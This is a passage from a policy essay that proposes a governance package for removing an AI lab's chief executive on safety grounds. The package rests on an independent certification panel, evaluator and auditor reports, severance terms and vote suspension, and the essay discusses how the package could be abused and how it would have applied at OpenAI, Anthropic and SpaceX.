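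METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders still had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. If METR certified a removal on the same terms, staff might see its verdict without the main reasons for it. That would still be better than what OpenAI's staff had in 2023, which was only the board's word.

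Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection matters most for certification, because a chief executive who expected a bad verdict could try to end the arrangement first.

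The terms have been improving, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an earlier part of the same report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

OpenAI's assessors would find it harder to judge a leader. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list, and none of the assessors can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it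 or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees' accounts and internal messages are probably the best evidence of whether the chief executive misled her colleagues.

Using evaluators as judges could also undermine their ordinary work. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. Employees might say much less if a casual remark could help remove their chief executive, and the chief executive would have a reason to narrow the team's access.

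Auditors are better suited to checking records, such as whether the lab obeyed an order to halt a model. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that company boards would independently review the auditors' reports. But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but she gives a good example: a firm that helped design a lab's controls could be hired to assess them.

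None of these groups can measure danger precisely. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to speak of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. A certifier that had to prove the lab's AI was dangerous would therefore almost never certify.

The package gives the certifier, a standing panel of three people, a narrower job. The panel decides whether the leader did what the board says she did, whether the directors had the evidence before they voted, and whether a reasonable director could have seen that conduct as a serious danger. The trust appoints members for single five-year terms, and the panel has a fixed budget that the lab can't cut. Members can't own shares in any AI lab or work for this one until three years after they leave.

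Evaluators and auditors serve as the panel's witnesses, and the panel receives their reports unredacted. Part of this already exists at OpenAI, where Transluce will give its complete findings to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can raise concerns directly with it. A panel starting from nothing would need weeks to give a first ruling after a dismissal, but one that has read such reports for months could do so within three days, which is about how long OpenAI's staff took to organise in 2023.

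The panel may be biased towards the trust that chose it, so the appeal goes to an arbitrator from elsewhere. Its members could also be wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outsiders' findings may have little influence on a lab's real decisions. The panel's findings would have some influence, since $50 million and a fifth of the votes depend on them.

### Ways to abuse the package

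A chief executive who wants to start her own lab might provoke her removal to collect the $150 million. The package makes this difficult. Unless the danger is urgent, the safety committee first orders her in writing to stop, and defying that order counts as cause. She also loses the instalments if she recruits her colleagues, whom a new lab would need most. She could still do something reckless that no order covered, but only until the committee noticed.

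Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose the leader wants to retire and asks friendly directors to dismiss her on false safety grounds. Even if the panel catches seven in ten such schemes and pays nothing when it does, the attempt is worth $45 million to her on average. The lab could offer $50 million to any leader who retires with a year's notice, so that retiring openly pays slightly more than colluding. But her unvested shares would then give her less reason to stay, so a cheaper remedy is to make every director who votes for the dismissal sign a sworn statement of the reasons. The panel should also check ordinary dismissals, since friendly directors could arrange one of those to get her $100 million.

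A board might label an ordinary dismissal a safety removal to suspend the leader's votes, but not to save money, because the label costs the lab $50 million. The opposite abuse seems more likely: a board that removes its leader over safety might blame poor results, which would be cheaper and would not alarm customers. The public would then never hear about the danger. The package therefore lets the leader, or any director, ask the panel to rule on whether the removal was over safety. The leader has a strong incentive to ask, because a ruling that it was would bring the leader $50 million.

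The payment can also be too small. If being in charge is worth $3 billion to the leader, $150 million is enough only if she thinks her chance of winning a fight over her removal is below about 5%. Raising the payment enough to deter her if she thinks the odds are even would cost $1.56 billion, so with a leader like this the lab has to rely on the votes, the panel and the fixed share-sale dates.

A payment of $150 million is 0.15% of the value of a $100 billion lab but 5% of the value of a $3 billion lab, where the directors might put up with a dangerous leader to avoid paying it. A cap of 0.5% of the lab's value would reduce the payment at the smaller lab to $15 million. Directors of any lab may also dread explaining why they are paying so much to someone they have just called dangerous. Publishing the terms when the leader signs her contract, long before anyone is angry with her, would make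 the payment easier to explain.

### OpenAI in 2023

The payment clauses would have had no effect at OpenAI in 2023, because Altman had no shares. The package also would not have stopped Microsoft from offering jobs to the whole staff.

The panel would have mattered more. The directors would have had to give it written reasons and evidence, and a careful panel would probably have wanted to interview the people described in Sutskever's unchecked memo. It might well have refused a safety certificate, since the board's stated reason for removing Altman was his lack of candour. A refusal on the Monday, as the staff letter was spreading, would have made Altman's return even more likely.

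The directors would have known this in advance, so they might have suspended Altman instead and spent the month finding out whether their case was sound. The employees' share sale would still have been at risk. But if the case had proved weak, Altman would have returned with less damage to everyone.

### Anthropic as now listed

Dario Amodei's unvested stock is so small next to what he already owns that the payment clauses would barely affect his decision.

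The package would help mainly after a successful vote, by making the decision harder to reverse. Amodei would leave the board for two years and lose his say over the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. A quick ruling that the evidence was sound would also give a wavering director a reason to hold firm. But if the panel refused to certify the evidence, that director would probably switch sides.

The founders would have to accept the change to their voting agreement, and Amodei the change to his contract. They might agree while nobody is trying to remove him, especially if the terms also protected him from being dismissed for caution. Without rewriting anyone's contract, Anthropic could promise that only the trust can end METR's access, and could send METR's unredacted findings to the trust.

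The package would not supply the fourth vote for dismissal, which the trust lacked in October.

### A lab whose founder holds most of the votes

If the chief executive in the example held most of the votes, she would be certain to win and would want $430 million to leave quietly, or about $3.1 billion if being in charge were worth $3 billion to her. She would probably never have to consider an offer, because she could replace the directors before they voted.

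The accord's safeguards have the same weakness at SpaceX, where Musk has about 85% of the votes. Stan reports that each signatory aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance. Musk chooses the directors who would sit on SpaceX's committee, so they could criticise him but not stop him from replacing them.

The clause that suspends a dismissed leader's votes would solve this, but only if the founder signed it and also promised not to replace the directors while they were considering a dismissal. A founder is most likely to agree when she needs something, such as money from investors who won't buy shares without the clause. Musk has little need to agree, since investors have bought SpaceX's shares without such a clause.

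A founder who refuses to give up any votes might still accept the panel. The panel could not remove her, but it could publish its findings. A regulator with the power to halt a model would then have evidence to act on.
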